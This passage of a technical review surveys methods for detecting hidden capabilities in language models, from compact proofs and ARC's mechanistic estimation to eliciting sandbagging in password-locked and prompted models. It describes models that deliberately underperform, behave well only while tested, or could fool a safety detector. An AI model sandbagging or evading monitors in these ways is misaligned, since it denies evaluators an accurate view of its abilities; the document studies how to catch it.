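where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. When $c$ is right, every cosine is 1. For other answers, the cosines are at different points in their cycles and largely cancel out. The network relied on five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all had a weight of 1, the answer 7 to 100 + 20 would score 5, and its neighbour 8 would score about −2.

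Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it started getting the other pairs right only much later. They used two progress measures to see what happened in between. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the clock mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. Both measures changed well before accuracy on the other pairs jumped, while an ordinary test would still have suggested that the network had learned nothing general.

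The measures depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers found by studying the finished network, so they could not have calculated the measures during training. The task is also so small that anyone can check all 12,769 pairs in a moment, which makes a structural measure unnecessary here, though the example illustrates what one could do.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The networks are transformers with one attention head and no MLP blocks, trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, were right on 99.92% of the sequences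 on average.

The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the sequence 10, 40, 41, 12, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 41, 23% on 40 and almost none on the other two, and 41 gets the highest logit. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

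A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights $M$ that a model of this design could have,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

The argument is short and covers every model at once. To get a guarantee for a particular model, one runs $C$ on its weights, and the length of the proof is essentially the number of calculations this takes. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof but no useful guarantee. Trying every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ calculations.

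An explanation of how the model works makes shorter proofs possible. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so Gross and colleagues only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, if the model is right on all sequences made from 41, 12 and 10 and all sequences made from 41, 12 and 40, it is also right on 10, 40, 41, 12. The table shows this proof and some shorter ones, with the bound averaged over the 151 models.

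| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, with two products of weight matrices simplified | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

The proof that checks three numbers at a time is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The last proof in the table is valid but useless, since random guessing would get about 1.6%.

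The bounds get worse because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Circuit researchers usually replace the parts of a model they haven't explained with average values, but Gross and colleagues have to assume those parts take whatever values would hurt the model most. Suppose that 100 small unexplained effects can each shift the right answer's lead by 0.1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 1. In the worst case they all push the same way, and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 3 before these shifts, the model would hardly ever make a mistake, but the proof could not guarantee that any of the model's answers are correct.

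In a deeper network, each layer also passes its errors on to the next. A worst-case error that grew by 10% per layer would be about 21 times as large after 32 layers. Gross and colleagues, whose own models have only one layer, regard this compounding as a key obstacle. Some of the leftovers may have no structure to find, and better interpretability would not help with those.

The same method can test how good an explanation is. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025) applies it to small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. The new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Earlier explanations did not lead to any useful bound. But this saving is much smaller than the four-millionfold one, and these networks have few enough inputs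 to check them all.

### Presuming that errors are unrelated

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to the ARC science questions or ARC Prize, does not require proof. Its researchers presume that errors don't line up unless there is a known reason they would, and they revise the estimate if someone points one out. In the example with 100 small effects, they would expect a total shift of about 1, not 10.

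ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a safety example of what this could achieve. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If someone has learned from the model's internals that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Measuring this directly would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs, but estimating the three rates separately would take about three million.

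Three million samples is a bare minimum, because a million random inputs miss a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time. More importantly, the estimate depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose whenever one condition holds, the other two also hold one time in a thousand. The true probability is then $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the link. Since testing can't check independence, the understanding of the internals has to be right about it.

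ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It says that for every network architecture there is an estimation procedure, and for every setting of the weights an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that the procedure

1. takes about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, for any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$;
2. has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is what one would expect from averaging over those inputs;
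3. is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy this requirement by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the procedure to do as well as sampling, on average over random contexts. With a 100-bit context, there are about $10^{30}$ answers, too many to write down.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally, a mechanistic procedure doesn't rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes ten bits, so it has 1,024 possible inputs, and nothing in the explanation suggests that its average output is anything but 0. Someone checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic procedure would return 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs. If the network does output 1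 on every input, ARC believes there must be a short explanation of why, and giving the procedure that explanation would correct the estimate.

Estimating without sampling makes more sense for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever someone is testing it than for something like the average height of a population, where sampling works well. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's work, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass any number of tests run before then.

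ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object that an algorithm uses to calculate the estimate. It may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so an evaluator could have a number for a capability without anyone knowing how the model does the task. Someone also has to find the explanation, so a variant of the principle requires a procedure that builds it during training, using no more than about as much computation as the training itself. One of ARC's researchers argues that watching the training is necessary because, in the worst case, someone could scramble the weights so thoroughly that studying the finished network would reveal nothing beyond its outputs.

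### Passing a distribution through the layers

The principle is a conjecture, but ARC has a working algorithm for one kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks consist only of MLP layers with random, untrained weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The algorithm estimates the network's average output over random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

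Instead of following individual inputs through the network, the algorithm follows a description of all of them at once:

1. Start with the input distribution. Each input number has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix $W$. If the numbers going in have means $m$ and covariances $\Sigma$, those coming out have means $Wm$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
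3. Apply ReLU. If a number $z$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point. Similar formulas give the new covariances.

4. Repeat this for every layer. The means at the end are the estimate.

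Estimates that assume a bell curve can be wrong after ReLU, because its outputs no longer follow one. For example, a network could apply ReLU to two independent inputs, subtract one result from the other and apply ReLU again. After the first ReLU, each number has a variance of about 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If the difference followed a bell curve, its average after the second ReLU would be about 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, which can't happen with a bell curve.

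Wu and colleagues reduce this error by also tracking how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. They use cumulants, a series of quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones capture lopsidedness. For an exact bell curve, all cumulants of third order and above are 0. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width, the number of neurons in a layer. The error shrinks with width because each number in a wide network is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums approximately follow a bell curve.

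Two different neurons have a covariance of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the terms that the algorithm drops for such pairs quickly become negligible as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues use a more accurate method for quantities in which one neuron appears more than once. When they left out this refinement and a smaller one, the error stopped falling with width.

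For a fixed number of layers, they prove that the best version reaches a given small error in time proportional to $n$, where sampling takes time proportional to $n^2$. The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, but the experiments used ReLU and gave the predicted scaling. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling by the clock, since nobody has seriously optimised them.)

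The results for rare events are the most relevant to hidden capabilities. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes its average output the probability of exceeding 3. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling that many inputs is less accurate than guessing that the event never happens. The algorithm's error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it remained more accurate than the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer, at around one in 57 million.

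### Random networks and trained ones

The algorithm relies on the weights being random, but a network's capabilities come from the structure that training gives its weights. According to ARC, departures from the bell curve that are negligible in a random network can matter a great deal in a trained one, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since training starts from random weights. The next step would be to update an explanation each time the weights change, but how to do that is still unclear. The ARC researcher who argues for watching the training writes that the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

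One of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggests the difficulty might appear quickly. They used the algorithm to train a tiny network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient, and they suspect the estimates got worse once the small network's weights were no longer random.

ARC has tested other methods for rare events on trained transformers, and Hilton describes experiments on models with one to four layers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) compares two approaches. Importance sampling tries prompts that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for how unusual those prompts are. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's logits on ordinary prompts and uses the tail to estimate the rare output's probability. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance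 sampling, which works by choosing prompts more effectively, did best.

### A contest between estimates and samples

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd turned the problem into the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random MLP and estimate the average activation of its neurons within a fixed amount of arithmetic. They could use any method, including running the network on inputs, although ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling.

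AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1, where the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that tracking third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold in networks with 4 layers but only 1.3-fold in networks with 32, and that it became unstable. Small errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without dying out.

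However, the leading published entries did use the weights. Some identified neurons that are almost always off, which a program can skip, and neurons that are almost always on, whose effect it can calculate exactly. Others replaced random inputs with 66,048 well-spaced directions. jamesrahenry (2026), who wrote the survey, reported in an August update that one team reduced its error by another 17.6% with a correction based on a calculation like ARC's for the early layers. The same team also built an estimator that ran no inputs. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method but about eight times higher than that of sampling with well-spaced directions.

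For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive, and the change worked. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September. The entry tracked third-order cumulants and used a low-compute approximation for part of the fourth order. Its score, which combines error and compute, was about 200 times better than pure sampling's. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. The rank and score come from the public standings before the 17 October deadline, and AIcrowd bases the prizes on a separate run with networks that no contestant has seen.

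The reversal fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the error of their method is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The ratio $L/n$ was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so for $K = 3$ the conjectured bound fell by a factor of about 500. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so its ratio is 1/128. Transformers also have attention heads, so the formula may not carry over, but the main obstacle with real language models appears to be their training rather than their shape.

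### Which inputs, and what counts as success

Both groups could average over inputs that are easy to describe. Gross and colleagues made every sequence of four numbers equally likely, and Wu and colleagues drew inputs from a bell curve. Nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. The ARC researcher proposes using samples of real prompts to learn what people ask for, while still studying the model itself mechanistically. The model needs this closer study because training may have shaped it to look good to its evaluators, a problem that people's prompts don't have.

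These methods also need a formula for success. "Names the largest of four numbers" and "exceeds 3" are easy to write as formulas, but "gives useful help with a cyberattack" is not. ARC imagines using another AI system to detect catastrophic outputs and estimating how often it would flag one. The analysis would then have to cover the detector too, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

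### The bound that absence needs

Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds, but ruling out a capability takes an upper bound. An upper bound on success can be restated as a lower bound on failure, since succeeding on at most 1% of inputs is the same as failing on at least 99%. However, the proof must then assume that the unexplained parts of the network help as much as possible, rather than do as much damage as possible. If a model seems to lack a capability, there is no mechanism to explain, so most of the network may count as unexplained, and the upper bound could easily end up near 100%.

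An upper bound on average accuracy also doesn't rule out success on particular prompts. If a model can name the largest of four numbers on at most 1% of the 16.8 million sequences, it might still succeed on 168,000 of them. To rule out any success, the bound would have to be below one in 16.8 million. For GPT-2, if all prompts as long as the sentence about Mary and John are equally likely, it would have to be below $10^{-65}$.

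Mechanistic estimates are better suited to such tiny probabilities, but they are not bounds. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the average error over randomly drawn weights, so the error on a particular network could still be large. Weights chosen to hide a capability are not randomly drawn, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling them would require access to the process that selected them.

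## Tests on models whose hidden capabilities are known

Evaluators could check a measure on models with known hidden capabilities, but such models are hard to find because nobody can be sure a model has a capability it has never shown. Researchers therefore build them by training or instructing a model that does a task well to do badly under certain conditions. A model that does worse on an evaluation than it can is usually said to be sandbagging.

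### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard tool for these tests in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. To hide coding ability, for example, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate good programs when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a weaker model with about a billion parameters. The trained model writes poor code unless the prompt contains the password.

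The experimenters then know two accuracies, $a_{\text{lock}}$ without the password and $a_{\text{pass}}$ with it. If someone who doesn't use the password raises the accuracy to $a$, they have recovered

$$\frac{a-a_{\text{lock}}}{a_{\text{pass}}-a_{\text{lock}}}$$

of the gap. Going from 10% to 55% when the password gives 70% is a recovery of 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so it may ask for the work of a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, tests on the locked models show whether a method finds capabilities that prompts could bring out, not those that someone could add by training stolen weights.

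Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. However, on several tasks, demonstrations from a mediocre model left performance well below the level the password unlocked, no matter how many were used.

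Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognise a good answer, because it rewards the model's own successful attempts. It recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on maths, because the locked model's attempts were so rarely right that there was little to reward.

These models may be easier to unlock than models with real hidden capabilities. The researchers usually took the good answers for password prompts from a copy of the same base model that they had tuned for the task, which could make the ability easier to elicit. In a toy task, small transformers that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. A real hidden capability might also depend on context in a more complicated way than on a single password. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor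 test of elicitation by prompting, because they made no special effort to keep clever prompts from working.

### Setting one number inside the network

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation techniques on locked models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that fine-tuning worked on both multiple-choice questions and code, while prompting helped only with the questions. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, failed.

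Le and colleagues think that steering failed because adding a vector is the wrong operation. They find the direction $v$ in which activations with the password differ on average from activations without it, and then replace an activation $h$ with

$$h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v,$$

where $t^{*}$ is the typical position along $v$ when the password is present. Steering pushes the activation some distance from wherever it happens to be, whereas this operation puts it at a chosen position.

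The difference matters because the lock behaves like a switch with a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position is about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers moved it between these values, accuracy stayed low until the position reached about 31, roughly 61% of the way, and then jumped. Setting the position to 0, which is below the threshold, recovered only about a third of the gap on average, while setting it to the password's value recovered 98%.

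On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A random direction recovered at most 1%. On three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

These results show that a lock can be a small addition that leaves the underlying ability intact, but they don't provide a measure of that ability. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked withheld knowledge of hazardous biology, so it seems to indicate only that the model is withholding something. The researchers still had to run the questions to learn what the model knows.

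The method also needs activations from a model that isn't withholding anything, and Le and colleagues mostly got these by entering the password. Without the password, recovery on the hazardous questions fell to about 28%. Directions taken from models told to fail recovered almost nothing in models trained to fail. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes an attempt to get around this problem by constructing suitable activations from the locked model and the correct answers.

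Hofstätter and colleagues had also built a harder model that combines the password lock with a defence called circuit breaking. Le and colleagues' method, fine-tuning and several alternatives each recovered less than 20% of the gap in their own version of this model, although the password still brought out nearly full accuracy. An evaluator without the password could easily have concluded that the ability was missing. The scoring method could also overstate recovery. When the researchers looked only at which answer letter the released model preferred, 89% of the gap seemed to come back, but the model's written output was largely incoherent. When they also required coherent text, only 35% came back.

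### Graphs of attention heads

Neuroscientists sometimes draw the brain as a graph that links regions whose activity rises and falls together, and have found that the links shift when people lie. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, applied this approach to attention heads. Their main experiments used prompts instead of a password. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, one prompt that asked for correct answers and another that gave an incentive to answer wrongly. The weights were the same under both prompts, so accuracy under the honest prompt shows what the model can do.

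They built a graph for each prompt as follows:

1. Run the model on 400 MMLU questions and record the output of every head at the last token before the answer.
2. For each pair of heads, measure how strongly their outputs vary together across the questions. Each output is a list of numbers, so the method looks for combinations of numbers in one list that correlate with combinations in the other. With correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K$, the strength of the link is $-\tfrac12\sum_r\ln(1-\rho_r^2)$. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give a strength of 0.97, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.37.
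3. Keep the strongest 25% of links and drop the rest, so that both graphs have equally many.
4. Sort the heads into communities, which are groups with many links among themselves. This step uses honest answers to 400 other questions, and the communities then stay fixed.
5. For each head, calculate the share of all other heads that are both linked to it and in its community.

The table shows the average share, with communities found by the Louvain algorithm. The last column is a control in which the researchers reworded the honest prompt.

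| Model | Honest | Sandbagging | Honest, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 7.02% | 5.94% | 6.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15% | 4.74% | 5.07% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.79% | 5.10% | 5.79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44% | 5.93% | 6.53% |

The share of connectivity within communities fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points under sandbagging, across all four models and all four algorithms. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points. The 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the four algorithms sort the same heads in the same four models. Better evidence comes from other prompts that Niyigaba and colleagues tried on Mistral and Qwen. Telling the model to answer at random, or never to answer, changed the share by at most 0.21 points. If the models obeyed, the fall under sandbagging does not come simply from failing to give right answers.

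The researchers then tested whether the graph identifies heads that matter. At the last token, they set to zero the outputs of the small percentage of heads that had lost the most links within their communities. As controls, they did the same with 20 sets each of random heads, random heads from the same layers, and random heads with similar numbers of links. In all 16 combinations of model and algorithm, zeroing the chosen heads restored more accuracy than the average for each control. Accuracy under the honest prompt never dropped by more than 1.25 points.

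On Mistral, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from about 24% to 53%, while removing random heads gave 22%. On Qwen, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. The gain on Mistral was smaller in a separate run on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, at 12 to 18 points depending on how the researchers measured the links.

They also combined the graph with existing elicitation methods. In a prefill, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply, committing it to state the correct answer. Noise injection adds random numbers to all the weights, in the hope of damaging the sandbagging more than the ability. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. For their own trained version, Niyigaba and colleagues left the rest of the model alone and learned a correction to the outputs of the chosen heads,

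$$z' = g\,z + u\,(v\cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the head's output. They started with $g$ and $u$ at zero, which is the same as removing the head. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, with four demonstrations for the methods that train on examples.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, nothing done | 24.3 | 27.3 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| Prefill | 30.8 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 27.8 |
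| Prefill, chosen heads removed | 36.8 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 31.8 |
| Five worked examples | 15.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 20.0 |
| Five worked examples, chosen heads removed | 19.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 47.1 |
| Noise injection | 33.0 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 40.7 |
| LoRA | 64.9 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 74.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1 | 63.6 | 62.4 | – |
| Learned correction to chosen heads | 71.4 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 76.8 |

The learned correction beat fine-tuning on all four models, and its results varied less from run to run. But on Qwen, five worked examples in the prompt did better than the learned correction, without any access to the network. Prompting can also make results worse. On Mistral, removing the heads gave 53% by itself but only 37% with the prefill.

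The graph helped less on models with a real lock. With five worked examples, a password-locked version of Mistral's instruct model reached 51.4%, and removing the chosen heads as well raised this to 52.7%. The learned correction reached 51.6%. Fine-tuning reached only about 18% and LoRA about 21%, which seems to contradict the earlier success of fine-tuning. A likely reason is that there were too few demonstrations. If Niyigaba and colleagues used four here as well, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions.

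The method still depends on prompts, because it compares a model's activations under two prompts, one of which has to bring out more of the ability than the other. For the locked models, the researchers didn't use the password and used the prefill in place of the honest prompt. That worked because the prefill already recovered much of the ability. If no known prompt made any difference, the method would have nothing to compare.

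The connectivity figure doesn't measure how much ability is hidden, either. It fell more in Mistral than in Qwen with all four algorithms, yet removing the chosen heads restored more accuracy in Qwen. The final measure was always benchmark accuracy. Niyigaba and colleagues also say that they have not established a causal relationship between the graphs and sandbagging. Their ablations show that certain heads help hold performance down, but not that the lost links are the reason. The graph is best used to decide where to intervene when trying to elicit a capability.

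### How many tokens away a capability is

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes a measure that does not require circuit analysis. A soft prompt gives the model lists of numbers directly, like those it normally makes from tokens. The method starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent, which was also used to train the model, until the model does the task as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

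The number of lists, or soft tokens, then gives a distance. If $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task examples $D$ with the best soft prompt of $n$ tokens, the distance to a performance threshold $T$ is

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}.$$

A model that needs one soft token to reach the threshold has the behaviour close at hand. If no number of tokens is enough, the behaviour may be out of reach from the input. Where there is no obvious threshold, Nordby instead looks for the point at which another token stops making a meaningful difference, called saturation. (The printed formula for saturation subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, so that any improvement at all would satisfy it.)

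The table shows the loss of the smallest model Nordby tested, which has 70 million parameters.

| Soft tokens | Repeat a one-token word | Repeat a nine-token phrase | Find a path through a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 1.11 |

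The model needs a prompt of at most four tokens to repeat a word, and a longer one to repeat a phrase. Its chess improved until the prompt reached about 512 tokens, where the loss was 0.99, but even then it struggled to produce legal moves. Saturation therefore shows the length at which adding tokens stops helping, and the loss is also needed to tell whether the model can do the task.

As a control, Nordby trained soft prompts to make models better at predicting ordinary text similar to their training data. The models should have no hidden capability at this task, and the soft prompts gave no improvement.

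Automatic prompt search is the strongest alternative to a circuit-based measure. It removes the evaluator's choice of wording, uses the whole network, and produces a number that evaluators can compare between models. It still requires examples of the task with the right answers, so an evaluator has to know which capability to look for. The search itself can also fail. Nordby had too little computing power to finish most of the training runs, and for the two larger models tested on the grid task, 64 tokens did worse than 16, although a longer prompt should be able to do at least as well.

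Le and colleagues tested a model with circuit breaking that they knew had a hidden ability. They trained a single soft prompt to work for every question, and it recovered at most 2% of that ability. Other researchers have defeated circuit breaking by optimising a separate soft prompt for each input, so a more thorough search might have succeeded.

There is also the opposite risk that a long soft prompt teaches the model something. Each soft token in the 70-million-parameter model consists of 512 numbers, so a 512-token prompt contains about 262,000 numbers, enough to carry a good deal of information about chess notation. A soft prompt also need not correspond to any text that a person could type.

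### A signal in the probabilities

Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, one can also look at the probabilities behind its answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this in *Latent Introspection* (2026). While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept such as "truth" or "death" to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They knew the right answer because they had added the vector themselves.

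The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone sampling answers would need about 39,000 per condition to have a good chance of noticing this difference, but it is immediately visible in the output probabilities. The researchers also converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as the network normally does only after the last layer. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

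Prompting made a large difference. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect injections, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The most accurate prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a block of meaningless filler text, and it gave 84% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. A tester would probably not have thought of that combination. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

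In a further test, the model had to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Its answers carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, so something specific to it had survived. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this might show only that traces of the injection persisted, not that the model recognised them as an injection. They claim only that some other capabilities could be hidden in the same way.

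An evaluator who looks at the probabilities and the intermediate layers can notice a weak signal with far fewer samples. These measurements still depend on the prompt, because each one is taken as the model responds to a particular question.

### Whether training reveals a capability or creates one

Training is the most dependable way to reveal a model's hidden capabilities, but it can also teach the model new ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model but sometimes also raised the scores of honest models.

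The amount of training needed to restore an ability is a rough guide to whether the model already had it. One example isn't enough to teach programming, so if one example brings back most of a model's coding performance, the ability was almost certainly there already. Recovery after a few hundred examples is harder to interpret, especially if the examples come from the same field as the test.

A more direct approach measures how much of a trained model's improvement can be reproduced without training the original model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine base models with versions that had learned to reason at length before answering. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found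 a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it take that step.

They then let the base model write the answers, with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. If the base model can already carry out the steps and only can't select when to use them, this combination should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

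For four models trained by reinforcement learning, combining the base model with the vectors closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 69.5% on grade-school maths as a base model, 95.5% with the vectors and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. The combination closed little of the gap for four other models, which had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. The paper reports an average of 11% for this group, but the figures in its results table average about 8% for the four models, and 11% only with a fifth model that had both kinds of training.

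Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation installs new ones. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. Random vectors made the base models worse, and choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. The claim about imitation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, the method might have failed to find the right vectors. One could also object that the reasoning model contributes a good deal by deciding when to intervene, even though the vectors changed only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning.

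If they are right about reinforcement learning, the 69.5% badly underestimated the base model. A search might have found the mechanisms, but it would not have predicted the 97.2%, which also depends on the judgment that training added.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar division of labour. Models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to what they were without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

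Base models already follow hints in plain text, though people often blame this habit on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a chat format, four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. Training the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format as much as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

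The heads' own weights hardly account for the difference. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the trained model, it followed hints about as often as before. An inspector who compared only the weights of those heads would therefore miss the change, which seems to be in how other parts of the network bring the heads into use. For example, a later stage of reinforcement learning made the models more susceptible to hints. Replacing a model's attention patterns in six middle layers with those of its counterpart from before or after this stage moved its susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the counterpart's level.

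Training can also produce an ability that seems to have been missing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues' finding that models detect injected concepts only after post-training.

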